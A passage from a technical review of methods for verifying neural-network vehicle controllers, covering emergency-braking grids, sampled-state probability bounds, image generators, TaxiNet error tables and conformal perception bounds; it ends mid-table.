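For example, suppose the forward bounds show that the car is at least 13 metres from the obstacle and moving at no more than 8 metres per second. At that speed, it would stop within 12.9 metres even with the brake off, so every state within the bounds is safe. Forward analysis alone would have to carry its widening bounds through up to 64 more steps to reach the same conclusion. This example uses only the dynamics, but the actual backward analysis also accounts for the controller's braking, which makes the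 dangerous set smaller.

Together, the methods verified 6,536 cells and falsified the other 3,464. The computation took 1,043 hours on Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Nearly all of that time went on cells that the earlier analysis had left open, and less than ten hours went on the 2,669 cells it had already proved safe. The earlier analysis took 374 hours, but the two totals aren't directly comparable because Cai and colleagues used different hardware and give their figure for the controller with 10 updates per second. On a colour version of the benchmark, with a generator whose latent variable is the sun's altitude, the 2026 procedure has so far settled more than 80% of the cells.

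The proofs have one numerical gap. The software computes its bounds in 32-bit arithmetic, and Akinwande and colleagues don't claim that these bounds remain sound once rounding errors are included. They use 64-bit arithmetic for the final comparisons and record any discrepancies between the two, which makes an undetected error less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Controllers that read the state directly

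*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round of an annual competition for tools that verify neural network controllers. Four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, in which the controllers read quantities such as position and speed directly rather than from camera images. None of the controllers has more than five hidden layers or about a thousand neurons, so all are much smaller than the combined networks for emergency braking. Even so, the list of solved and unsolved problems was essentially the same as in 2025.

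In one unsolved benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit while docking. Simulated runs look stable, but the computed reachable set grows until it is too large to be useful. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the safety condition, which is nonlinear because the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. In another difficult benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart. It acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run has 500 steps, and they suggest that such frequent control makes the bounds looser, as it did for the braking car. The tool CORA succeeded only after its developers shrank the starting range to 40% of its original size in each of four dimensions, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume.

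The competition also includes a simplified version of VerticalCAS in which the intruder flies level and the tools may assume one fixed choice of pilot acceleration at each step instead of considering every possibility. With the least favourable choice, two tools proved safety when the pilot's aircraft initially descends at 19.5 feet per second, but found violations for the three faster descents in the benchmark.

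Training can make a controller easier to verify. In a navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds to verify a controller with standard training and about 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of possible states.

The competition's controllers are small, but some of its systems have 12 state variables. The braking and taxiing systems have huge networks but only two state variables, so researchers can cover their state spaces with a grid. For 12 variables, a grid with 100 cells per dimension would need 10²⁴ cells. The competition tools avoid this by following a small set of starting states for a few seconds. Cai and colleagues warn that their own method's running time could grow exponentially with the number of state variables.

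### What the share of verified cells means

The 2026 procedure verified 65% of the cells, measured by area on a chart of distance and speed. This figure could be read as the car's probability of stopping in time only if every combination of distance and speed were equally likely at the start of an encounter. Even then it would be a lower bound, because falsified cells can also contain safe states.

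The percentage also depends on where the grid ends. If engineers extended it from 60 to 120 metres and all the new cells passed, the verified share would rise from 65% to 83% with no change to the controller. On the present grid, more than half of the verified cells require no braking, so a controller that never braked would be safe in roughly 38% of all cells.

The verified share is 65%, but the probability of a collision in actual traffic could be almost anything, because it depends on which distances and speeds occur. Every encounter would end safely if the car always detected obstacles 50 to 60 metres ahead while driving at 10 to 15 metres per second. If obstacles always appeared 10 to 20 metres ahead at speeds of 20 to 25 metres per second, the car would collide every time, since it needs at least 25 metres to stop from those speeds.

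The map of cells can still support a probabilistic guarantee. Given a distribution of starting states, an engineer could add up the probabilities of all the verified cells to get a lower bound on the probability that the surrogate system stops in time. This bound would need no distribution over the latent variables, because every verified cell is safe for all permitted latent values. The method would require data on how encounters begin and a complete map, which is only practical when there are few state variables. With more variables, engineers can instead draw starting states at random and verify only those.

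## Lane following and drone flight: guarantees from sampled starting states

A drone's position and orientation take seven numbers to describe, far too many for a grid like the one in the braking analysis. Ma and colleagues instead draw 2,000 starting states at random, verify the controller from each one, and use a statistical bound to extend the result to the starting states they didn't draw. They apply the method to a taxiing aircraft, a simulated car and a miniature car that follow a lane, and a drone. Their guarantee is probabilistic over starting states and covers the worst case over images.

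Ma, the lead author, had earlier used an image generator to verify controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, and proposed combining several controllers to get stronger guarantees (*Towards Verified Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Lane-Following*, 2024).

### Why sample the states but not the images

The method treats states and images differently because engineers can collect states much more easily than images. A company that records road traffic can label each recording with the car's position in its lane, and so sample from the distribution D of starting states without a formula for D. Ma and colleagues point to the public driving datasets Waymo and KITTI as sources of such recordings. Since D may include rare and extreme cases that a standard distribution would miss, they use a bound that holds for every distribution.

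The bound requires independent draws. Two thousand consecutive frames from one drive would repeatedly show nearly the same situation, so they would be far weaker evidence than 2,000 frames from different drives.

Nobody has such recordings for every kind of weather, light and road surface, so the analysis assumes the worst case for the images. A starting state passes if no sequence of latent values leads to an unsafe state within a horizon of K steps.

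### From generated images to real ones

A proof about generated images applies to the real camera only if the two are close enough. Ma and colleagues state this as an assumption. In the notation used for the closed loop, where h(s, w) is the real image in state s and surroundings w, it is

sup over s and w of [ inf over z of ‖h(s, w) − g(s, z)‖ ] ≤ ε

The inner part is the distance from a real image to the nearest generated image for the same state, which Katz and colleagues also measured for their recall curve. The outer part takes the largest such distance over all states and surroundings. In words, every image the camera could take in a given state lies within ε of some image the generator can produce for that state.

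This condition is demanding, but it allows the generator to produce fog far too often or far too rarely, as long as it can produce fog at all.

Under this assumption, by the first theorem, the real vehicle's reachable set lies inside that of a widened surrogate system. In each state of the surrogate, the controller may receive any image within ε of any generated one.

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. At the start, both sets contain only the starting state. Suppose that after t steps the widened set contains every state the real vehicle could be in. By the assumption, for any image the camera could deliver in one of those states, some latent value gives an image within ε of it, so the widened system allows the real image. Given the same image, the controller takes the same action in both systems, and the dynamics then give the same next state. The widened set therefore also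 contains every state the real vehicle could be in after t + 1 steps.

If the widened set contains no unsafe state for K steps, neither does the real set. The surroundings may change from one step to the next, so the result also covers a cloud passing over midway. The result still holds if the verifier computes an overapproximation of the widened set.

Widening makes the verifier's ranges larger at every step. Suppose the generated images alone lead to steering angles between 2 and 8 degrees, and a change of one unit in image distance can alter the steering by up to 5 degrees. With ε = 0.3, the verifier must cover angles from 0.5 to 9.5 degrees, a range 50% wider. A larger ε therefore makes the assumption more plausible but the proof less likely to succeed.

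### What 2,000 starting states can prove

The second theorem turns the number of verified starting states into a probability. If V of N sampled states pass, then with confidence 1 − δ,

Pr(safe for K steps) ≥ V/N − √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

To see why, let α be the probability that a randomly drawn starting state passes verification. Each of the N samples passes independently with probability α, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the share that pass, V/N, differs from α by t or more is at most 2e^(−2Nt²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for t gives the square root in the formula. By the first theorem, every state that passes is safe with the real camera, so the probability of safety is at least α.

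Ma and colleagues use N = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. The deduction is then

√( ln 40 / 4,000 ) = √( 3.689 / 4,000 ) ≈ 0.030

Even if all 2,000 states pass, Hoeffding's inequality gives a bound of only 97.0%. An exact calculation gives a much stronger bound from the same sample. If a random state passed with probability p, all 2,000 would pass with probability p²⁰⁰⁰, which is below 5% whenever p is below 0.05^(1/2000), or about 0.9985. Engineers who see 2,000 passes can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.85% of starting states pass. That leaves room for failures in 0.15% of starting states, a twentieth of the 3% that Hoeffding's inequality allows. Reaching 99.85% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 820,000 starting states, all of which would have to pass.

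The advantage shrinks when more states fail:

| States verified out of 2,000 | Hoeffding bound | Exact one-sided binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 97.0% | 99.85% |
| 1,900 | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 47.0% | 48.1% |

Hoeffding's inequality subtracts the same margin from the observed share of passes, whatever that share is. Random variation in the share is largest near 50% and almost vanishes near 100%, so the margin is most excessive at the high pass rates safety engineers want. Both bounds are valid, and replacing one with the other wouldn't require any new verification.

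Ma and colleagues compute a bound for each of many horizons from the same 2,000 states. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a relative of Hoeffding's inequality, covers all the horizons at once with the same deduction of 0.030 as for a single horizon. It applies because a state that passes for K steps also passes for every shorter horizon. Drawing several conclusions from one sample usually requires a larger deduction, since each is another chance to be wrong. Engineers who picked the best of several controllers by their scores on these states would therefore need a correction or a fresh sample.

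The size of the deduction doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which is the main advantage over a grid. But unlike a grid, a sampled bound doesn't show where the dangerous states are. Under a bound of 97%, the remaining 3% could consist entirely of starts on sharp bends. The bound would still be correct for the traffic the engineers sampled, but it would give no useful guarantee for a car driven only on mountain roads.

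### Training a controller to pass

Both theorems apply to any fixed controller, however it was trained. But an ordinary controller may pass verification from few starting states, even if it drives well, because the verifier's bounds on it are too loose. Ma and colleagues therefore train the controller so that these bounds are tight.

They start from an "anchor" controller that already works. For the aircraft and the cars, it is a network that imitates a tuned PID controller, a conventional feedback law that steers according to the current, accumulated and changing error. For the drone, they train it by reinforcement learning. They then continue training with a loss that has two parts, each with its own weight:

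loss = λ₁ × performance loss + λ₂ × safety loss

The performance loss keeps the controller good at its task. It is the squared error between the controller's actions and the correct ones for the path-following vehicles, and the usual reinforcement learning objective for the drone. Without this term, a drone that only hovered in place might look ideal, since it would never break an altitude limit.

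The safety loss uses the verifier's bounds on a safety score, such as the distance from the lane centre. If the upper bound over K steps is σ⁺ and the lower bound is σ⁻, then

safety loss = (|σ⁺| + |σ⁻|) / (K − 1)

For example, suppose the verifier finds that over 11 steps the car stays between 0.2 metres left and 0.6 metres right of the centre. The safety loss is 0.8/10 = 0.08. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, computes its bounds with differentiable operations, so the training software can calculate how a small change to each controller weight would change the bounds. Lowering this loss pulls the car towards the centre, as a loss computed from simulated runs would, but it also makes the network easier to bound.

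Most starting states soon become easy, and further training on them achieves little. Ma and colleagues therefore keep the difficult ones in a buffer. During a warm-up period, they move the hardest few per cent of each training batch into it. Later batches combine a fixed share of states from the buffer with random ones. Each state's difficulty score η is the safety loss plus the amount by which either bound exceeds the safety limit β. States are drawn from the buffer with weight e^(αη), where α is now a tuning constant, so harder states are chosen more often.

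If the limit is 1 metre, a state with bounds of −0.4 and 0.6 metres over 11 steps has a score of 0.1, and a state with bounds of −0.4 and 1.5 metres has a score of 0.19 + 0.5 = 0.69. With a tuning constant of 5, the second state gets about 19 times the weight of the first. A state can also enter the buffer before any bound crosses the limit, because the safety loss is already high for a car that drifts quickly towards the edge of its lane. If training makes a difficult state easier, harder ones can replace it.

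The third part of the method is to train first for safety over a few steps and then extend the horizon in stages. Early in training, bounds over a long run would be too loose to give much guidance about which weights to change.

### Four vehicles

Ma and colleagues trained a separate image generator for each vehicle:

| Vehicle | Training images | Image size | Safety condition |
|---|---|---|---|
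| Taxiing aircraft in X-Plane 11 | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | at most 12.5 m from the centreline |
| Car in CARLA | 20,000 | 8 × 16 | at most 1 m from the lane centre |
| F1Tenth miniature car | 400, after training on the CARLA images | 8 × 16 | at most 1 m from the lane centre |
| Drone in AirSim | 20,000 | 64 × 64 | altitude between 0.2 and 15 m, roll and pitch at most 1.2 radians |

All the generators are conditional generative adversarial networks that produce greyscale images from the state and ten latent variables. For the aircraft and the cars, the generator is a fully connected network with four layers. According to the 2025 preprint, which doesn't yet include the drone, Ma and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator and then distilled it into this smaller network. Katz and colleagues had used much the same method, but Ma and colleagues added a penalty for images that the discriminator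 classified as artificial. The drone's larger images required a convolutional generator. Its images are less precise, though Ma and colleagues judge that they keep the features the controller needs.

The CARLA images come from several simulated towns and a range of environmental conditions, so they are more varied than the images in the 2021 taxiing study, which cover 200 metres of runway. The F1Tenth car is a physical, one-tenth-scale vehicle that drives through a model city. Its dataset has 400 hand-labelled images, and any error in the labels passes into the generator. An error of 2 centimetres corresponds to 20 centimetres for a full-size car.

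Some of the safety limits extend beyond the positions covered by the generators' training images. The aircraft images cover positions up to 10 metres from the centreline, but the aircraft counts as safe up to 12.5 metres. The CARLA images cover 0.8 metres on either side of the lane centre, and the limit is 1 metre. If a reachable set includes positions outside the training data, the verifier still relies on the generator's images of them. The closeness assumption is least certain at these positions, where a wrong steering command would also do the most harm.

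Ma and colleagues report the same 1-metre limit for the miniature car as for the CARLA car, but do not say whether they scaled it. If they did not, the limit in the model city corresponds to 10 metres on a full-size road, or about three lanes.

The drone's task is to fly past an obstacle, but the listed safety conditions concern altitude and tilt. A tilt of 1.2 radians is about 69 degrees. A drone could satisfy all of these conditions and still hit the obstacle, so the verified probability, as described, isn't the probability of avoiding a collision.

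### Results by horizon

The comparison includes three existing methods for training safe controllers. RESPO uses reinforcement learning with repeated estimates of which states are reachable. SAC-RCBF adds a control barrier function as a layer during training. This function is a mathematical safety margin that the controller must not use up. VSRL verifies reachability over gradually longer horizons during training, an idea that Ma and colleagues adopted.

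The tests of ordinary performance used 100 random starts of 200 steps each. In the path-following tasks, the reward for each step is 1 − min(1, |d|/β), where d is the distance from the centre, so a perfect run scores 200 and a CARLA car that always stays 0.2 metres off centre scores 160. The new controllers performed about as well as the alternatives on these tasks and clearly better on the drone. VSRL couldn't train a drone controller because it has to verify the controller over its entire input space, which isn't feasible for images of 4,096 pixels.

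For the safety guarantee, Ma and colleagues verified each controller step by step from the 2,000 sampled starting states. Each run starts from a single point instead of a cell, so the uncertainty after the first step comes only from the images, and it then grows with later steps. They plot the resulting probability bound against the horizon for each vehicle, without listing the values, and report that their controllers have significantly higher bounds than all the baselines. Each curve must start at or below 97% and cannot rise as the horizon grows.

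The result shows that the training method works for its stated purpose, but it doesn't show that the other controllers are more dangerous. A starting state can fail verification because the controller is unsafe from there or because the bounds are too loose. RESPO and SAC-RCBF don't train for tight bounds, whereas the new method trains on the same bounds used to compare the controllers. To separate the two explanations, engineers could search for unsafe runs from the states that failed verification, as Akinwande and colleagues did for the braking car.

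The probability also refers to the distribution the 2,000 states came from, which the conference paper doesn't describe. If the states were spread evenly over a range of positions and headings, the bound would be no better a guide to normal driving than the share of verified cells was for the braking car. The theorem would cover real traffic if the engineers sampled states from it, but these experiments used simulators and a model city, which can't substitute for real traffic.

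### A diffusion model as the generator

Adversarial networks are no longer the only practical way to generate images. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy picture, so that software can turn pure noise into an image by subtracting what the model predicts. Ma and colleagues built a version of this for the taxiing aircraft:

g(s, z) = ψ(z) − φ(s, ψ(z))

Here ψ is a network that expands a short latent vector into a noise image, and φ predicts the noise to remove for state s. Ordinary diffusion models start with as many random values as the image has pixels. With ψ, the verifier again has to handle only a few latent variables.

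In X-Plane, controllers trained with the adversarial generator earned higher rewards and had higher safety bounds than those trained with the diffusion generator. This is some evidence for the simpler design, but only against this version of diffusion. Most diffusion models remove noise in many small steps, while this one removes it in a single subtraction. A version with 20 steps would pass the image through φ 20 times for every time step of the aircraft, and the verifier's bounds would loosen with each pass.

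A fair comparison of the two generators would consider how closely each can match real images as well as how many starting states pass. A higher safety bound alone doesn't make a generator better, because each bound applies only to its own surrogate system, and less variety in the images makes a proof easier, as in the taxiing case.

### The average error and the largest error

Ma and colleagues checked their closeness assumption with real images, or simulated ones for the simulators. They took a separate test set for each vehicle and searched for the latent values that brought the generated image closest to each test image. They repeated this for generators with 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 16, 32 and 64 latent variables. In all four settings, the average squared error per pixel fell rapidly as the number of latent variables grew, and fairly few were enough for good matches. The search may miss the best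 latent values, so the true errors could be smaller than the measured ones.

This is a fairer test than one on the training images, but it gives the average error over a sample, while the theorem requires the largest error over all states and surroundings. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 aircraft images have a squared error of 0.0005 per pixel and the other ten have an error of 0.05. The average is 0.001, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.36 for an image of 128 pixels. The ten images that the generator reproduces worst are at a distance of 2.5, so a proof with ε = 0.36 would cover only the other 990.

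Averaging the error over pixels can also hide a missing small object. An obstacle that fills 4 by 4 pixels takes up 16 of the 4,096 pixels in a drone image. If the generator left it out completely, the mean squared error would rise by at most 0.004 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, even though those pixels matter most for the flight.

A test set can bound how often the error exceeds ε, but it cannot establish the largest error over all possible surroundings. If 2,000 independent test images were all within ε, the exact binomial calculation would show with 95% confidence that at most 0.15% of images from the same source lie further away. The guarantee would no longer cover every image, and the small chance of a miss at each step would add up over a run.

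The theorem also requires the verifier to apply the widening by ε. Ma and colleagues give no value for ε in either the preprint or the conference paper, and their description of the verification runs mentions bounds on the controller's output and the dynamics but no widening. They also don't state which range of latent values the verifier covered. They drew latent values between −1 and 1 in training, and a narrower range in verification, such as the one Katz and colleagues used, would need a separate check of closeness.

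If the runs left out the widening, the first theorem doesn't apply to them, and the reported probabilities describe only the surrogate system, as the taxiing and braking proofs do. Adding the widening would make every pixel a separate input again, as in the taxiing case, and the drone's images have 4,096 pixels. Ma and colleagues name greyscale images, low resolution and the small number of latent variables as the current limits of their method, and a proof that included the widening would probably reach those limits sooner.

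## Runway taxiing with perception errors measured from data

All the proofs about image-based controllers so far depend on how well generated images match real ones. If the controller contains a perception network that estimates the vehicle's state, engineers can leave out the images and model only the errors in those estimates. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023). They counted how often the network misread the aircraft's position and heading in labelled images, and used the frequencies as probabilities in a Markov model. From this model they computed the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway. Only the network's readings are random, and the model draws them afresh at every step.

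The network is TaxiNet, which Boeing is developing to keep aircraft on the centreline. It has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels, or 216,000 input values, compared with 128 for the controller that Katz and colleagues verified with an image generator. The network's size does not affect the analysis, because the Markov model contains only the network's outputs.

### From an error table to transition probabilities

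A Markov model of this kind needs a finite list of states, so Păsăreanu and colleagues divide the aircraft's position into five categories (far left, left, centre, right and far right) and its heading into three (left, straight and right). The aircraft fails if it is more than 8 metres from the centreline, which puts it off the taxiway, or if it points more than 35 degrees away from the centreline, which is too far to manoeuvre easily.

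The test set contains 11,108 images labelled with the true position and heading. The table shows how TaxiNet read the heading:

| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing the bottom row by its total of 1,972 gives the model's probabilities for an aircraft that heads right. It appears to head left with probability 0.107, straight with 0.377 and right with 0.516. A similar table covers position. When the aircraft is right of the centreline, TaxiNet places it in the centre with probability 0.339, on the right or far right with 0.660, and on the left with 0.001.

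The controller turns each pair of readings into one of three commands: turn left, turn right or go straight. An aircraft that is right of the centreline and heading right needs to turn left. It goes straight instead if TaxiNet reads it as centred and heading straight (probability 0.339 × 0.377 = 0.128) or as right of the centreline but heading left (probability 0.660 × 0.107 = 0.071). A third combination adds less than 0.001. The aircraft therefore continues to the far right with probability 0.199. It turns left and straightens out with probability 0.764, and it turns further right and exceeds 35 degrees with probability 0.037.

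Multiplying these probabilities treats errors in position and heading as independent. If glare on the lens tends to cause both errors at once, the true probability of their occurring together is higher than the product. Păsăreanu and colleagues assumed independence to keep the model simple, and note that a joint table for position and heading would be more precise.

### The chance of leaving the taxiway

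The model checker PRISM computes the probability of failure with the same kind of recursion as the collision avoidance analysis. The error tables give a probability for every action, so the recursion doesn't need to assume the worst action in each state.

The aircraft starts on the centreline, heading straight. It can leave the taxiway in three moves, most likely on the right. The aircraft turns right from the centre with probability 0.266, mainly because TaxiNet misclassifies 30% of straight headings as left. It then fails to correct its course with probability 0.199, and fails again from the far right with probability 0.172. The probability of this sequence is the product of the three, 0.0091.

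Păsăreanu and colleagues plot their results as curves without listing the values, but they print the full model. Calculating from its transition probabilities gives approximately the following:

| Moves | Run-time check | Leaves the taxiway | Turns too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| 3 | Yes | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 29 | No | 21% | 26% |
| 29 | Yes | 14% | 13% |

A run ends at its first failure, so without the check nearly half of all 29-move runs fail. This rate is unrealistic for an aircraft because each wrong command can move the modelled aircraft across a whole category, and an estimate that is wrong by 10 centimetres counts as a full error if it crosses a category boundary. TaxiNet puts only 62% of images in the correct position category, although its average position error is about 1.2 metres.

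But the figures aren't upper bounds either, because an error table averages over all positions in a category, whereas the collision avoidance analysis took the worst position in each cell. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) similarly objects that perception models of this kind may not be conservative and could lead engineers to accept an unsafe system.

### A run-time check on the network

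Some patterns of neuron values inside TaxiNet tend to accompany large errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a separate set of 5,554 images to train a decision tree to find these patterns in the network's last three hidden layers. The tree learned rules that pick out images on which TaxiNet's position estimate is wrong by more than 1 metre or its heading estimate by more than 5 degrees. One rule, which combines eight conditions on individual neurons, applied to 755 images, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

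In operation, the aircraft discards any image that matches one of the selected rules and takes another. After ten rejected images in a row, it aborts. On the main test set, the rules rejected 1,983 images, or 18%. Among the remaining images, 76% of headings and 66% of positions were correct, up from 70% and 62% on the full set. For aircraft right of the centreline, however, the share of correct positions fell from 66% to 63%. Over three moves, the check roughly halved the probability of each failure.

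The model treats repeated images as independent, so ten rejections in a row have a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about one in 30 million. But a second picture of the same patch of runway, taken a moment later, will probably be nearly identical to the first, and the check may well reject it too. The real aircraft would then abort much more often than the model predicts. Even when it doesn't abort, the second image may be no easier to read than the first.

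### Confidence intervals for the frequencies

A frequency from a finite sample is an estimate, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to calculate how much this uncertainty could change the result. FACT replaces each frequency in the model with an unknown and derives a formula for the probability of failure in terms of these unknowns. It then computes a confidence interval for each unknown from the image counts and searches for the lowest and highest values of the formula within those intervals.

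For the three-move path, the formula multiplies three probabilities. With invented intervals of 0.25 to 0.28, 0.18 to 0.22 and 0.14 to 0.20, the product lies between 0.0063 and 0.0123. This result is valid only if all three intervals are correct. Three separate 95% intervals guarantee that with only 85% confidence, so each interval must be wider to reach 95% confidence in the result.

The test set has the fewest images from the positions where data matter most, the last ones before the aircraft leaves the taxiway. It has 629 images from the far right and 398 from the far left, compared with 4,084 from the centre. TaxiNet never placed the aircraft on the left in the 629 far-right images, so the model gives this error a probability of zero. However, an exact calculation shows only that the error rate is below about 0.5%, with 95% confidence. This uncertainty hardly affects a result of 0.9%,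 but it would matter for a target of one in a million.

FACT became slow when the model included errors that had never occurred in the data, so Păsăreanu and colleagues removed them. This barely changed the interval on a shorter run, where they could compare the two versions. Even so, FACT could handle only three moves within two hours, so the intervals support only the short runs. PRISM, by contrast, computes the 29-move result in under a tenth of a second. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) instead turns TaxiNet error counts into intervals for a shield, which is software that blocks risky actions during operation. The shield uses these intervals to track where the aircraft might be.

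Confidence intervals also assume that the test images come from the same distribution as those the aircraft will encounter. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) shows how much this matters by giving separate TaxiNet tables for bright and dark conditions. When the aircraft was centred and straight in bright conditions, the network classified its state correctly 964 times and misclassified it as centred but heading left 44 times. In dark conditions, it was correct 499 times and made that error 621 times. The 2023 controller responds to this error by turning the aircraft away from the centreline.

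Another error in dark conditions looks worse but does no harm in this control loop. When the aircraft was left of the centreline and heading straight, the network was correct only 125 times, and 765 times it classified the aircraft as centred but heading left. The controller turns right in both cases, which is the correct command.

A table that pools bright and dark images would average out the difference between them, even though an aircraft may make its whole run in the dark. Pooling more images wouldn't correct this. Engineers would have to add lighting to the model as another state variable or analyse each lighting condition separately.

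### Conformal bounds on perception error

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a sample of past errors into a bound on the next one. It requires only that the errors be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, and it works whatever the shape of their distribution. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable.

Suppose engineers have n calibration errors and want a bound that holds with probability 1 − α. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position

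k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The new error is equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it is no larger than the k-th calibration error with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. With 1,500 errors and α = 0.05, k is 1,426, and the bound is the 75th largest error.

The 95% coverage is an average over calibration samples, so the bound from a particular sample can cover slightly fewer than 95% of new errors. With 1,500 calibration errors, the actual coverage is usually within about one percentage point of 95%.

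Errors within a run are generally not exchangeable, because consecutive images look alike and the vehicle moves through easy and difficult places in a particular order. Whole runs from independently drawn starting states are exchangeable, so engineers can score each run by its largest perception error and apply the method to those scores. If a camera stays blurred for an entire run, that run counts as one bad case, so the method accounts for lasting causes of error that the Markov model leaves out.

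A single bound for the whole state space can be very loose if most large errors occur in one part of it. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the state space into M regions and computes a bound for each. A run's score in a region is its largest error there, and each bound fails with probability at most α/M. The probability that any of the M bounds fails is then at most M × α/M = α.

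More regions let the bounds follow the errors more closely, but each bound must be more conservative. With 1,500 runs through every region and α = 0.05, each bound is the 25th largest error for three regions and the 10th largest for seven.

The next step is an ordinary reachability analysis with the known dynamics, which allows the controller in each region to receive any estimate that differs from the truth by no more than that region's bound. If the bounds hold throughout a run, the vehicle stays inside the computed reachable sets. It therefore stays inside them with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is over the starting state, the perception errors of the whole run, and the draw of the calibration runs. If the sets contain no unsafe state, the vehicle is safe with at least the same probability.

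Bounds that hold with very high probability require many runs. For α = 0.0001, the formula gives a finite bound only with at least 9,999 calibration runs. With seven equally weighted regions, it requires at least 69,999 runs through each region.

### Mountain car and racing car

Waite and colleagues tested their method on mountain car, a standard control problem in which a car with a weak engine must drive back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from a greyscale image. The controller receives the true speed, because the network can't infer speed from one image. They simulated 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps with blurred images. The network had trained only on images that varied in contrast. They used 500 runs to choose the regions, 1,500 to set the bounds and 2,000 for testing.

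The track is 1.8 units long. The table gives the largest width of the reachable set at any step, for 95% bounds:

| Error bounds | Largest width | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|
| One bound for the whole track | 0.939 | 1,066 s |
| A separate bound for each time step | 0.225 | 1,044 s |
| Three optimised regions | 0.203 | 2,084 s |
| Seven optimised regions | 0.115 | 5,249 s |

With one bound, the reachable set covers more than half the track and is of little use. Using seven regions makes the set about half as wide as the one from the existing method, which uses bounds for each time step. The computation takes five times as long because a reachable set that overlaps two regions splits into branches, which the tool must follow separately.

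Waite and Geng later extended the method to regions in several dimensions and gave each region its own share of α. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner instead of a camera. They proved with 95% probability that the car stays about 21 centimetres from the walls for 50 steps. Computing bounds for each time step instead of for each region gave 20 centimetres, and the reachable sets had almost the same total area. The large improvement on mountain car may therefore depend on how strongly blur affects certain parts of that track.

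In both studies, the calibration runs used the same controller as the verified system. A different controller would take the car through different states, where the perception errors may be larger, so engineers who change the controller need new calibration runs.

### When the network outputs only an action

These methods need a network that outputs an estimate of the state. Many controllers map pixels directly to a motor command, so they have no perception error to measure. *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) instead trains small networks to copy such a controller. Each copy receives the true state rather than an image, and a verifier can compute its reachable sets. A conformal bound on the difference between the original controller and the copy then determines how much to widen these sets.

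They measured the difference in two ways. The first was the largest distance between the two vehicles' paths from the same start, which they added to the finished reachable sets. The second was the largest difference between the two controllers' actions, which they added to the action at every step. They calibrated each region of starting states with 60 runs and α = 0.05, so the bound was the third largest difference. The table shows the share of safe cells that each method verified when several copies covered different parts of the state space. A cell counted as safe if all ten simulated runs from it reached the goal.

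| Benchmark | Conformal prediction alone | Difference between paths | Difference between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 27% |
| Pole on a cart | 67% | 75% | 72% |

In the simulations, at least 97.9% of the cells that each method verified were safe, more than the 95% the theory requires. Bounding the action gave worse results because the allowance is counted at every step, so its effect accumulates. The distance between the paths already includes these effects and is counted only once.

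### Contracts and camera geometry

Engineers can also start from the safety proof and work back to the perception errors it can tolerate. A perception contract specifies, for each true state, the set of estimates the perception network may return. A worst-case analysis proves that the vehicle is safe for every estimate in that set, and engineers then check whether the network stays within it. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) learns the centre of each set from data, then analyses the control program to choose a size and shape that keep the vehicle safe. The safety proof uses no probabilities, but *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that researchers check the network's compliance on data because the perception system is too complex for a proof. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid this dependence on data in *NNLander-VeriF*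 (2022) by using camera geometry. They relate an aircraft's position to the image of the runway with a mathematical model of a perspective camera, and verify this model together with the landing controller. The proof then depends on how accurately the model describes the real scene.

### Compared with an image generator

The methods based on measured errors make fewer assumptions about images. They don't require a range of latent values, a threshold for similarity between images, or a generator that can reproduce every view. They also work with full-size images and large perception networks, which the verifier doesn't have to analyse.

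However, the result depends directly on a representative labelled sample, because the error table doesn't cover conditions missing from the images. A generator also learns from a sample, but a worst-case proof covers every image the generator can produce, including combinations of conditions that the sample doesn't contain. The table also applies to only one perception network. After retraining TaxiNet, engineers would have to run it on the labelled images again and rebuild the table, though they could keep the old table if they changed only the control law. A generator can be used with any new network that takes the same kind of image.

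The two approaches also give engineers different information about a failure. With a generator, engineers can use the latent values of a failed run to produce the images that misled the controller, then inspect those images or use them for training. A Markov model gives only a sequence of misreadings, such as a straight heading read as left followed by two failures to turn back. Engineers can still inspect the 211 labelled images in which TaxiNet read a right heading as left, and may find a common cause such as a shadow across the centreline. But those images come from different moments, and the model can't show what the camera would have recorded during the failed run.

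## What the guarantees assume, compared across the cases

Leaving out the images, as the TaxiNet analysis does, replaces one set of assumptions with another. The table compares the six cases.

| Case | What the probability is over | How the analysis treats images | Link to the real camera | Where tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
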